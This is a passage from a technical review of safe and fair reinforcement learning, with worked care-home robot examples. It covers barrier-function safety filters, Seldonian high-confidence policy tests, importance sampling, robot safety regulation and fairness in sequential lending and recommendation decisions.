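where $u$ is the command, $f$ describes how the state changes without it, and $g$ describes the command's effect. In the standard form, which Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, also use, every command must satisfy

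$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there, so $h$ may fall quickly while it is large but must stop falling when it reaches zero.

This condition has the form $a^\top u \ge b$, with $a^\top = \nabla h\, g$ and $b = -\nabla h \cdot f - \alpha(h)$. It divides the possible commands into an allowed half and a forbidden half. The filter picks the allowed command closest to the policy's command $u_\pi$. If the motors can deliver it, this is

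$$u = u_\pi + \max\big(0,\; b - a^\top u_\pi\big)\,\frac{a}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Suppose the care-home robot is driving towards a resident who is standing still, and the robot must stay at least half a metre away. Let $x$ be the gap in metres, so $h = x - 0.5$. If the command $u$ is the robot's speed and $\alpha(h) = h$ per second, the condition becomes $u \le x - 0.5$. At a gap of 3 metres, the robot may drive at up to 2.5 metres per second, so the filter leaves the policy's command of 2 metres per second unchanged. At 1.5 metres, the filter reduces that command to 1 metre per second, and at half a metre it stops the robot.

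If the resident walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the condition becomes $u \le x - 1.5$. The robot must now stop at 1.5 metres and reverse if the resident comes closer. A robot that cannot reverse, or has a wall behind it, then has no permitted command. A barrier function gives a guarantee only if there is a permitted command in every state it classifies as safe. This is hard to ensure around moving people, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists finding a suitable $h$ as the method's main drawback.

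Most motors control acceleration, which does not immediately change the gap, so the motor command would not appear in the simple condition. To account for momentum, the engineer can subtract the braking distance and use $h = x - 0.5 - v^2/(2a_b)$, where $v$ is the robot's speed and $a_b$ is its braking rate. When $h = 0$, the condition requires full braking.

### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

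Filters can correct a policy in three ways. Suppose a robot can turn at any rate from −1 to 1, but only rates from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe at the moment, and the policy chooses 0.8:

- **Replacement** discards the 0.8 and uses another safe action, either a random one or the fallback controller's.
- **Projection** moves it to the nearest safe value, 0.5. Barrier functions usually work this way.
- **Masking** lets the policy choose only among safe actions. For continuous actions, the survey's version shrinks the whole range to fit, so 0.8 becomes 0.4. It also turns a harmless 0.4 into 0.2.

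*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares these methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a small drone steady in gusts of limited strength. The drone moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The table shows some of the average rewards for trained drone policies over 30 test episodes, and values closer to zero are better. Replacement here means substituting a random safe action for an unsafe one.

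| Training algorithm | Violation rate without a filter | No filter | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 94% | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| TD3, continuous actions | 95% | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0% | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

No policy violated the limits when it had a filter. Each method earned more reward than the other filters with one of these algorithms, but replacement did best on average across all five in the study. Replacement also intervened less. With the SAC algorithm, it changed about 5% of actions, while projection changed about 50%.

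Projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of what is safe, which often leaves little room at the next step. Small rounding errors can then leave the filter with no solution, so it still needs a fallback controller.

The unfiltered policy with discrete actions also had no violations in its 30 test episodes, but only the filtered policies are proven to stay safe however the gusts vary within the assumed limits.

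A fixed penalty for each intervention improved results in this benchmark, which seems to contradict Thumm and colleagues. This is probably because the tasks differ. A drone holding steady rarely needs actions near the safety limit, but a robot that has to reach a button among moving obstacles often does, so a penalty also discourages useful behaviour.

### When nobody has the equations

The methods described so far need equations that model how the robot moves. Several groups use data instead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) recorded 500 time steps of each simulated robot moving at random in an empty space. Their method uses these data to compute sets that contain the robot's possible future positions. If a set overlaps an obstacle, the method adjusts the planned actions to remove the overlap, and the robot brakes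 if this fails.

The table compares this method with a policy trained without a safety layer.

| Simulated robot | Collisions, unfiltered | Collisions, filtered | Goal reached, unfiltered | Goal reached, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small wheeled robot | 48% | 0% | 42% | 57% |
| Drone with four rotors | 59% | 0% | 54% | 76% |

A drone with six rotors flying in wind also had no collisions, compared with a 63% collision rate without the filter. The theorem guarantees safety at all times, but it requires a bound on how sharply the robot's motion can change between similar situations. Selim and colleagues estimate this bound from the recorded data, and the evidence that 500 steps were enough is only experimental. They also assume that obstacles stand still and that the robot perceives them accurately, so the result doesn't yet cover a corridor with residents.

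A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an outcome and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses one to predict the robot's motion. Before each action, a safety filter simulates that action followed by a simple backup controller. The filter allows the action if the predicted states, including their uncertainty, stay within the safety limits and end in a region where the backup controller can keep the robot safe forever.

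This guarantee is probabilistic, and the small risks allowed at each step again add up to a limit on the risk for the whole run. In eight of the ten tasks, it guaranteed at least a 98% chance that a run would be safe, and at the end of training Goodall measured 100% safety in all ten. In one obstacle task, a Lagrangian method earned about 50% more reward than the filtered policy, but all its runs were unsafe.

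The guarantee holds only once the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Early in training, before they were, the filtered agent broke its limits. Someone must also supply the backup controller and its safe region in advance, and this can determine how useful the robot is. On a simulated hopping robot, the filter intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and got a perfect safety score, but the backup controller was controlling it the whole time.

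Two other methods learn a limit on commands more directly:

- Lavanakul and colleagues train a network to draw the line between allowed and forbidden commands, without a barrier function. It learns from examples of commands that did or did not lead out of a known safe region. In simulations, the learned filter came close to one built from the true equations, and engineers can reuse it for new tasks. But a network can misclassify a command, so this safety is measured and not proved.
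- Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, need no separate filter. They force the policy network to be a simple linear function in a buffer zone just before the limit. If it slows the system enough at the corners of the zone, a theorem extends this to the whole zone, even for a system with momentum.

The theorem of Bouvier and colleagues covers a single linear limit on a system without random disturbances. It also requires an upper bound on how far the true motion departs from a linear approximation, and data alone cannot guarantee this bound. Their demonstrations are a simulated pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing, and neither involves people moving unpredictably.

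### When the robot has only a camera

All these filters receive positions and speeds as numbers, not camera images. Goodall adds noise to the numbers, and Thumm and Althoff allow for a known measurement error. If a perception network locates a resident to within 10 centimetres, the filter can enlarge the resident's capsules by 10 centimetres and the proof still holds. But if the network misses the resident, the filter has no capsule to enlarge. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore concludes that engineers would have to verify the perception system too. A later section discusses people whom sensors detect less well than others.

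Even a perfect detector cannot detect people outside its line of sight. In their navigation tests, Thumm and colleagues gave the filter the exact position of every obstacle, because the simulated distance sensor could not detect obstacles hidden behind others. A care-home robot would have to assume that somebody might step out of any open door. If people may move at 2 metres per second, the earlier formula requires the robot to slow to 0.46 metres per second each time it passes a doorway one metre away.

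Some researchers try to avoid explicit positions. They train a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how the list will change after an action. A second network learns from human-labelled examples which latent states lead to failure, and the filter blocks actions that lead towards them. This can cover harms that are hard to express as distances, such as spilling a hot drink. But any proof would apply to the world model's predictions and not to the building, so the safety of such filters has to be measured by testing. If a trolley hides a resident and the latent state contains no information about that person, the filter cannot take them into account.

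The same difference matters for vision-language-action models, the large networks that turn images and instructions into movements. By late 2026, these models control physical arms and humanoid robots as well as simulated ones. An engineer can put a safety filter between the model and the motors, as *VLSA* proposes. If the filter locates people using the model's own cameras, its safety depends on another neural network to interpret the images correctly.

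The proof by Thumm and Althoff does not depend on how the policy chooses its targets, so in principle it would cover an arm controlled by a general model. The filter can also use separate sensors. Thumm and Althoff used motion capture, which is practical in a laboratory but hardly in a care home, but they note that the filter would also work with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects when somebody crosses it. The curtain would detect only that a person is somewhere beyond the beams, so the robot would have to move more cautiously. Such a setup could offer proven protection from a moving arm today, though it would not stop a general model from handing a resident the wrong medicine.

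### Safe driving by rule

A car in traffic cannot allow for everything that others might physically do, or it would never pass an oncoming vehicle. Responsibility-sensitive safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, instead assumes that other road users behave within reasonable limits. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

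$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to $a$ before it reacts and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$.

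Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is half a second, $a$ is 2, $b_{\min}$ is 4 and $b_{\max}$ is 8 metres per second squared. The gap must then be at least 40 metres. The rule does not restrict a learned planner while the gap is larger. Once the gap becomes too small, the car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder after its reaction time. Similar rules cover oncoming traffic, cars alongside, right of way and hidden pedestrians.

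The car is guaranteed not to cause a collision, as the rules define cause, but it can still be in one. If the front car hits a wall and stops faster than $b_{\max}$ allows, 40 metres may not be enough. Engineers also have to choose the numbers, and a larger $b_{\max}$ makes the car safer but slower in traffic. This compromise suits roads, where drivers share a set of rules, but it suits care homes less well, because a confused resident who steps in front of a robot has broken no rule and still needs protection.

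### What standards and the law require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has one part for industrial robots and another for the workplaces that use them. It includes earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, such as speed and separation monitoring and contact force limits, and adds cybersecurity requirements. These rules concern safety functions, such as a monitored speed limit or a protective stop. A manufacturer can therefore keep a learning policy outside the safety functions, provided that those functions can always override it. The standard does not cover care-home robots, because personal care robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482.

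The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, explicitly covers machines whose behaviour changes after sale, using the term "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise while the machine's behaviour develops in the intended way. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The machine must also record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to show these data to the authorities on request.

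If a safety function relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer cannot certify compliance alone, and an independent body has to assess the function. This requirement would probably apply to a robot whose brakes depend on a person detector that keeps learning after sale. A care-home robot with a learning policy and a fixed, verified braking filter would probably avoid it, because the part that protects people doesn't learn.

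If a care home retrains its robot in a way that the manufacturer did not plan, and this creates a new hazard and calls for new protective measures, the retraining can count as a substantial modification under the Regulation. The care home then takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected part of the robot.

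## How can data show that a new policy is safe before it is used?

A safety filter checks one movement at a time, so it misses harms such as slower service for wheelchair users. An algorithm can check for these harms before a care home's manager installs a new policy. It uses the log of what the home's current robot has done to estimate how much harm the new policy would do, and rejects the policy unless there is good enough evidence that it is safe.

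Thomas, da Silva and colleagues generalized this approach in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The method handles injury and discrimination the same way, because the user decides what to measure.

### What the user asks for

The user defines a function $g(\pi)$ that is positive if policy $\pi$ behaves unacceptably and zero or negative otherwise. To prevent injuries, $g$ could be the expected number of contacts per shift under the new policy minus the number under the old one. To prevent discrimination, it could be the gap in fast-delivery rates between wheelchair users and other residents, minus a tolerance of 0.05.

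Let $D$ be the data, $a$ the learning algorithm and $a(D)$ the policy it returns. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where the user chooses $\delta$, for example 0.05.

This probability describes variation in the data, not in the robot's shifts. A given policy is either acceptable or not, but an unrepresentative log can make an unacceptable policy look acceptable. If 100 care homes collected separate logs and ran the algorithm with $\delta = 0.05$, we would expect at most about five to get an unacceptable policy. However, more than 5% of the policies that pass can be unacceptable. If the algorithm proposed an unacceptable policy in all 100 homes, up to about five might pass, and all of those would be unacceptable.

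Researchers at the University of Massachusetts explain on their website, *AI Safety*, that users only need to recognise harm in a record, for example by marking the days on which a patient's blood sugar fell too low, and do not need to know which policies cause it. For fairness, users can write a formula. The software described in *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) accepts one stating that the rates of favourable decisions for men and women may differ by at most 0.15.

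### Choosing a candidate and testing it

A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and also pass the coming test. This step is called candidate selection.
3. It uses the other part for the safety test, which calculates an upper bound on $g$ for this candidate. The bound is too low with probability at most $\delta$.
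4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The data must be split between selecting a policy and testing its safety because selection favours policies that look safe by chance. If an algorithm compares 1,000 equally harmful policies on the same data, the one that looks safest probably scored best by chance. Testing it on fresh data removes this advantage. The safety test alone provides the guarantee, so candidate selection can use any method, including a large neural network, without weakening the guarantee.

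"No solution found" may mean that there are too few data or that the user's requirements cannot all be met, since some definitions of fairness conflict. The care home would then keep its old policy. Thomas and colleagues count this outcome as safe, which is reasonable only if the old policy is acceptable. An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would satisfy the definition, but as *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) notes, it would have no value.

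The test also cannot repair a policy that it rejects. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts certifying a policy in this way with regulating a policy that someone else has trained, which Seldonian algorithms cannot do.

### How many histories does the test need?

A history is the record of one run, here one shift. Suppose that each history gives an independent and unbiased estimate of how the new policy would score on a measure of harm between 0 and 1, such as the share of urgent requests served late. Suppose also that the manager knows the old policy's average exactly. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the upper bound

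$$\bar{g} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average of the estimates of $g$, $b$ is their range and $m$ is the number of histories.

Let $\delta = 0.05$ and $b = 1$, and suppose the new policy appears to reduce the harm by 0.02, so $\bar{g} = -0.02$. With 1,000 histories, the margin is 0.039 and the upper bound is $+0.019$, so the algorithm rejects the policy even though it looks better than the old one. With 10,000 histories, the margin is 0.012 and the bound is $-0.008$, so the policy passes. With the same estimate, the policy needs about 3,750 histories to pass.

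The margin shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the inequality is poorly suited to rare injuries. A margin of one in a million would require about 1.5 trillion histories, whereas the $3/n$ rule from the section on testing requires three million, provided that none contains an injury.

Student's t-test usually needs far fewer histories because it uses the measured spread of the data instead of their full possible range. If the standard deviation in the example is 0.2, the margin with 1,000 histories is only 0.010, and the policy passes. But the t-test assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues therefore call algorithms that rely on it quasi-Seldonian. In their simulated example of job applicants, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time,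 while the version with the t-test needed about 10,000.

This saving is dangerous when injuries are rare. If 1,000 histories contain no injury, the measured spread and the t-test's margin are both zero. The test would then give an injury rate of exactly zero, even though the data are compatible with a rate of 0.3%.

### Scoring a policy that has never run

The log contains histories from the old policy, not the new one. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to histories that the new policy would produce more often. If $\pi_0$ is the old policy, $\pi$ the new one and $c(H_i)$ the harm in history $H_i$, the estimate is

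$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(\prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}\right) c(H_i).$$

Suppose the care-home robot passes two junctions on each trip and goes either slowly or fast at each. The old policy chooses each speed half the time, and the new policy goes slowly 80% of the time. A slow choice therefore has a ratio of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and a fast choice a ratio of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. The harm is a close pass, a trip on which the robot comes within half a metre of someone.

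| Speeds at the two junctions | Trips in the log | Trips with a close pass | Weight | Weighted close passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 25 | 1 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| One slow, one fast | 50 | 6 | 0.64 | 3.84 |
| Fast, fast | 25 | 10 | 0.16 | 1.60 |
| All | 100 | 17 | | 8.00 |

The old policy had close passes on 17% of its trips, and the estimate for the new one is 8%. The residents' behaviour also affects how likely a history is, but residents respond to the robot's actions in the same way under both policies, so their behaviour cancels out of the ratio and the estimate doesn't require a model of it.

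This method works only if the old policy had some chance of choosing every action that the new one might choose. If the old robot always went fast, its log contains no information about going slowly. Many existing decision rules, including some risk scores that judges use before trial, always give the same answer for the same input, so this method cannot use their records to evaluate a different rule.

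*Learning to Call* (2025) gives a real example with only one step. In a field trial, a mobile health service for mothers placed calls in one of seven time slots, chosen at random. The researchers used these calls to estimate how often women would have answered if the service had called each woman in the slot where she had answered most often before. They gave calls in that slot a weight of 7 and all other calls a weight of 0. From 25,109 calls, they estimated an answer rate of 43.6%, slightly lower than the 44.8% for random slots. They made this estimate without trying the new policy on anyone.

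With weights of up to 7, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 5.4 percentage points on these data, far more than the difference of 1.2 points. The researchers instead checked the result by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data.

### Why long interactions are harder

The weight is a product with one factor per decision, so it can become very large. In the example with two speeds, the average weight is always 1, but its variance after $T$ decisions is $1.36^T - 1$, which is 0.85 after two decisions, about 21 after ten and nearly five million after fifty. A typical history, with 25 slow and 25 fast choices, has a weight of about 0.00001, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a few unusual histories.

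The safety test also needs more histories as the number of decisions grows. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that a guarantee needs a bound on the product of the ratios. After two decisions the largest weight is 2.56, so the range $b$ also rises to 2.56, and confirming an improvement of 0.02 takes about 25,000 histories instead of 3,750. After ten decisions the largest weight is 110, and the number of histories rises to 45 million. The care-home robot makes ten decisions in a single second of driving. Importance sampling is therefore much better suited to a few large choices, such as which resident to serve first, than to steering.

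Evaluating one policy is easier than finding the best one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the data only have to cover what this policy would do, and recommends using confidence intervals to decide whether to deploy it. *PERRY* (2025) tries to get more from scarce data by calculating such intervals from both real and synthetic histories.

Engineers with a good simulator can run the new policy in it, so they don't need the weights. *SMC-ES* (2026) aims to guarantee, with confidence $1-\delta$, that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of scenarios will end in a safety violation or a reward below a stated minimum. This would limit how often the policy fails, not just its average harm, but the simulated scenarios have to resemble real ones.

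### Insulin for a simulated patient

Thomas and colleagues tested a quasi-Seldonian algorithm on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. A person with this condition injects insulin before a meal to prevent high blood sugar, but too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. A dose calculator typically uses the formula

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood sugar} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrates in the meal}}{CR},$$

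in which $CF$ and $CR$ are settings that differ from person to person. With $CR = 10$, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate calls for 6 units of insulin, and with $CR = 8.5$ it calls for about 7.

The patient was simulated, using a simulator that US regulators accept as a substitute for some animal trials. Each day, the calculator drew its two settings at random from a range that a doctor might have chosen, which included settings that often caused low blood sugar. The algorithm then considered 27 narrower ranges, each a quarter the size of the original. It could adopt one only if the data showed with 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) that low blood sugar, with severe episodes weighted more heavily, would not become more common.

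Drawing the settings once a day avoided the long product of ratios, since each day had only one random choice. With only 27 candidates, the algorithm also did not need to split the data. It tested them all on the same histories and compensated with a much stricter $\delta$ for each test. A model of a similar patient helped reduce the variance of the estimates.

The researchers ran 200 trials with different amounts of data. The algorithm sometimes found an acceptable change after one month of data and always did after five. It never chose a range that made low blood sugar more common. The same algorithm without the safety test often did, although its reward also penalised low blood sugar. The test caused little delay, because the version without it needed about 75 days of data before 95% of its choices were safe, and the version with it began to return new settings frequently at about the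 same point.

For all ten simulated adults, the rate of unsafe changes stayed well below 5%. This is good evidence that the method can work with realistic amounts of data, but it is not clinical evidence, and Thomas and colleagues say that neither algorithm is ready for patients. The guarantee is also relative to the patient's old settings, so a patient whose old settings cause frequent low blood sugar could get new ones that are just as bad.

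### Grades, loans and lessons

The same test can limit discrimination. Thomas and colleagues used the entrance exam scores of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict their average grades, on a scale from 0 to 4, over their first three semesters. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors for the two groups differed by 0.27 to 0.28 grade points. The quasi-Seldonian versions had to keep this difference within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Their differences were 0.01 to 0.03, and their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

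Adding a fixed penalty for discrimination to the standard method worked only with the right weight. With a weight of 0.1 the difference was still 0.26, but with a weight of 1 it fell to 0.04. As in constrained reinforcement learning, nobody could have known the right weight in advance. With the safety test, a bad choice of weight may reduce accuracy but is unlikely to produce an unfair result.

In another experiment, the researchers predicted whether a student's grade point average would exceed 3.0 and tested five definitions of fairness, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. Only their algorithms reliably enforced all five. Two established fairness methods each violated at least one, often when they had little data.

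Unlike grade prediction, many decisions about people involve actions. In a contextual bandit, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an agent observes a person's features, takes one action, and sees only that action's result. A bank's log, for example, shows repayment only for applicants who received loans. Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, combined the safety test with importance sampling for this setting. Because the agent acts only once per person, the importance weight has a single factor, which avoids the problem of long interactions.

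The bandit algorithm RobinHood produced fair policies in tests on loan approvals, predictions of reoffending, and a tutoring system with real users. These policies performed competitively with those of other bandit algorithms. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) objects that RobinHood is hard to scale to large datasets with many features, and that its strict guarantee might greatly reduce performance. A later section covers fairness when one decision affects the next.

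The 2025 work on fair representations applies the guarantee earlier, to the numerical summary of a person, such as a user embedding. The method tests whether any later model that uses only this summary could violate demographic parity by more than $\varepsilon$. If the summary passes, its owner can share it without checking each later model, again with confidence $1-\delta$ that none will exceed this limit.

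### A safety test for language models

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the test to language models with up to about three billion parameters. They trained one network to score how helpful an answer is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. For candidate selection, they used the Lagrangian method with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the harm score. For the safety test, they ran a t-test on the average harm score of answers to prompts held back for this purpose.

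In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, the algorithm never returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 9% would still complete 30 trials without a failure about 6% of the time. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the test never had to reject a model. In single trials at five stricter limits, the new method met all five, while an earlier method without a safety test exceeded the two strictest.

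The guarantee covers only the average score from the cost model. The cost model still classified 1% to 3% of the new models' answers as harmful, and the safety test will not detect any kind of harm that the cost model fails to recognise.

### Repeated tests and changing residents

The probability $\delta$ applies to one run of the algorithm. Over $k$ runs, the chance of at least one unacceptable policy can rise to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a robot that adopts a new policy every night has no guarantee after 20 nights. The engineer could instead divide the 0.05 among a year of nightly tests. With Hoeffding's inequality, each test would then need only about three times as many histories. But each test also needs histories that did not influence the choice of the candidate. If the engineer keeps adjusting a rejected policy and testing it on the same data, it may eventually pass by chance.

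The guarantee also depends on future histories coming from the same distribution as the log. A log from a home where most residents walk unaided is weak evidence that a policy will be safe in a home where most use wheelchairs. Even the same residents may react differently to a new policy. Chittepu and colleagues point out the same problem for language models, whose users may start to ask for harmful content in new ways.

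Researchers have relaxed this assumption. UMass' *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists methods for environments that change over time and for using one city's data to train a model that stays fair in another city with different demographics. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) extends the approach to agents that work with unfamiliar teammates. These methods still need some assumption about how the future may differ from the past.

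Corrupted data are another risk, especially when weights are large. In the ten-junction example, one false entry with a weight of 110 among 10,000 histories can shift the estimate by 0.011, more than half the improvement the test was meant to confirm. The toolkit's website also lists a version that protects against deliberately corrupted data.

### Harms that nobody defined

A Seldonian algorithm limits only the harms the user defines. In the insulin experiment, the simulated patient spent more time with high blood sugar after the change, because the constraint covered only low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a limit on high blood sugar instead. Each of the 27 candidates would have broken this limit or lowered the overall reward, and the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every trial. More data would not have helped, because the two aims conflicted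 for this patient and these candidates. A doctor would have to decide how much high blood sugar to accept in exchange for fewer dangerous lows.

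## How can discrimination be prevented when one decision follows another?

The loan algorithms in the previous section treat each applicant as a separate case. But a loan changes the borrower's credit record, which affects the next decision about the same person. Decisions also influence who applies again and which results the lender sees. A policy can satisfy a fairness measure today and still widen the gap between groups over the following years.

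### A fair loan that lowers a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied one round of this feedback in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their simulations, repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. In one version, the bank gains 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default. A loan is then profitable on average only if the chance of repayment is above 80%, but it raises the borrower's expected score whenever that chance is above 67%. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore never make a loan that lowers the borrower's expected score.

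A fairness constraint can change this. Suppose that 900 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. In group A, 60% have a 90% chance of repaying, compared with 20% in group B, and everyone else has a 50% chance. A profit-maximising bank lends only to the applicants with a 90% chance. Under demographic parity, the bank keeps its profitable loans to group A and makes 40 additional loans in group B, all to people with a 50% chance of repaying. Equal opportunity, which equalises approval rates among people who would repay, requires 49 such loans.

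| Bank's rule | Loans to group B | Average change in group B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20 | +10.5 |
| Demographic parity | 60 | −4.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 69 | −7.9 |

Under parity, about 20 people repay loans that the profit-maximising bank would have refused them, and about 20 others default. A default lowers a person's score by twice as many points as a repayment raises it. Liu and colleagues prove that both fairness measures can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how the scores are distributed.

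D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) simulated many rounds of lending in *Fairness Is Not Static*. A bank constrained by equal opportunity lent more to the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising bank did, but the credit gap between the groups also widened, so whether the constraint helped depends on whether one measures lending or creditworthiness.

Decisions also determine what data the system receives. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* points out that an employer can observe job performance only among the people it hires, so its data don't show which rejections were mistaken. The bank's log in the previous section has the same problem. People may also leave a system that serves them badly. In *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a recommender system that serves the majority best, loses minority users,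 and then learns from data in which the majority is even larger. Similarly, if wheelchair users in the care home stop asking for deliveries because they always wait too long, the robot's record will contain fewer late deliveries.

### Judging each action by its long-term value

Reinforcement learning can take later effects into account, because it already estimates them. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total of discounted rewards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, forbid an agent to favour an action with a lower long-term value:

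$$\pi(a \mid s) > \pi(a' \mid s) \quad \text{only if} \quad Q^*(s,a) > Q^*(s,a').$$

The agent must, with high probability, follow the rule throughout learning. The best policy satisfies the rule, so following it doesn't reduce the agent's reward once the agent has learned all the values. Before then it does, because an agent that hasn't yet learned which of two actions is better has to choose both equally often.

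Suppose an agent must make 20 choices in a row. Each time, one option leads forward and the other leads back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. An ordinary learner can remember which options lead forward and use them to reach choices it hasn't tried. A learner bound by the rule must choose at random until it has evidence that going forward is worth more, so it will reach the end only about once in $2^{20}$ attempts, roughly once in a million. Jabbari and colleagues prove that the time such a learner needs to find even a reasonably good policy can grow exponentially with the number of states. They also give a much faster algorithm for an approximate version of the rule.

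The rule also allows discrimination when the reward favours it. The care-home robot in the first section served wheelchair users last because that order earned slightly more reward, so its behaviour satisfies the rule. *FAReL* similarly argues that flagging more transactions from one continent as fraudulent may be inappropriate even if fraud is more common there.

### Limiting the gap between groups

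Another approach is to limit the difference in total reward between groups, in the same way that constrained reinforcement learning limits expected cost. Song and colleagues give each group $i$ its own transition function $P_i$, so the model can represent a default that hurts one group more than another. If $J(\pi_i; P_i, r_m)$ is the group's expected total reward on task $m$, every pair of groups must satisfy

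$$\big|J(\pi_i; P_i, r_m) - J(\pi_j; P_j, r_m)\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every task } m.$$

The tasks matter because one system often has several goals. A recommender might be fair across groups in the clicks it gets but unfair in how long users stay.

During learning, the transition functions are only estimates. The algorithm therefore compares an optimistic estimate of one group's reward with a pessimistic estimate of the other's, and accepts a policy only if even this exaggerated gap stays within $\varepsilon$. While the estimates are too rough for any policy to pass this test, it uses a starting policy known to be fair. A theorem shows that, with high probability, no policy used during learning breaks the limit. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states, and somebody has to supply the starting policy and know how large its gap is.

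For larger problems, Song and colleagues use neural networks without this guarantee. They test the method on simulated robots that learn to run forwards and backwards. Robots with different bodies, such as one with ordinary feet and one with feet twice as large, represent the social groups. Compared with a method that constrained the two tasks alternately, theirs reduced the larger of the two gaps by 17% to 58% in six pairings. The experiment shows that the optimiser works on bodies that respond differently to the same command, but it provides little evidence of how people respond to loans or recommendations. The method also trains a separate policy for each group, which the law may not allow where the groups are defined by race or sex.

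La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, use a penalty instead of a limit. One part of the penalty grows with the gap in rewards so far, and the other with the gap in predicted future rewards. They tested it in a harvesting game in which some players move more slowly than others. The penalty produced fairer policies by all three measures they used. Total rewards fell, with slow and fast players losing similar proportions of theirs.

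Equalising rewards can mean simply making the better-off group worse off. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) instead maximise the total reward while requiring that every group receive at least $\alpha$.

They also cover groups that overlap. Suppose the care-home robot delivers quickly to 80% of men in wheelchairs and 80% of women without them, but to only 20% of women in wheelchairs and 20% of men without them. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 50% for men, for women, for residents in wheelchairs and for residents without them, so the unfairness appears only in the combinations. With 30 yes-or-no attributes there are about a billion combinations, far too many to check one at a time.

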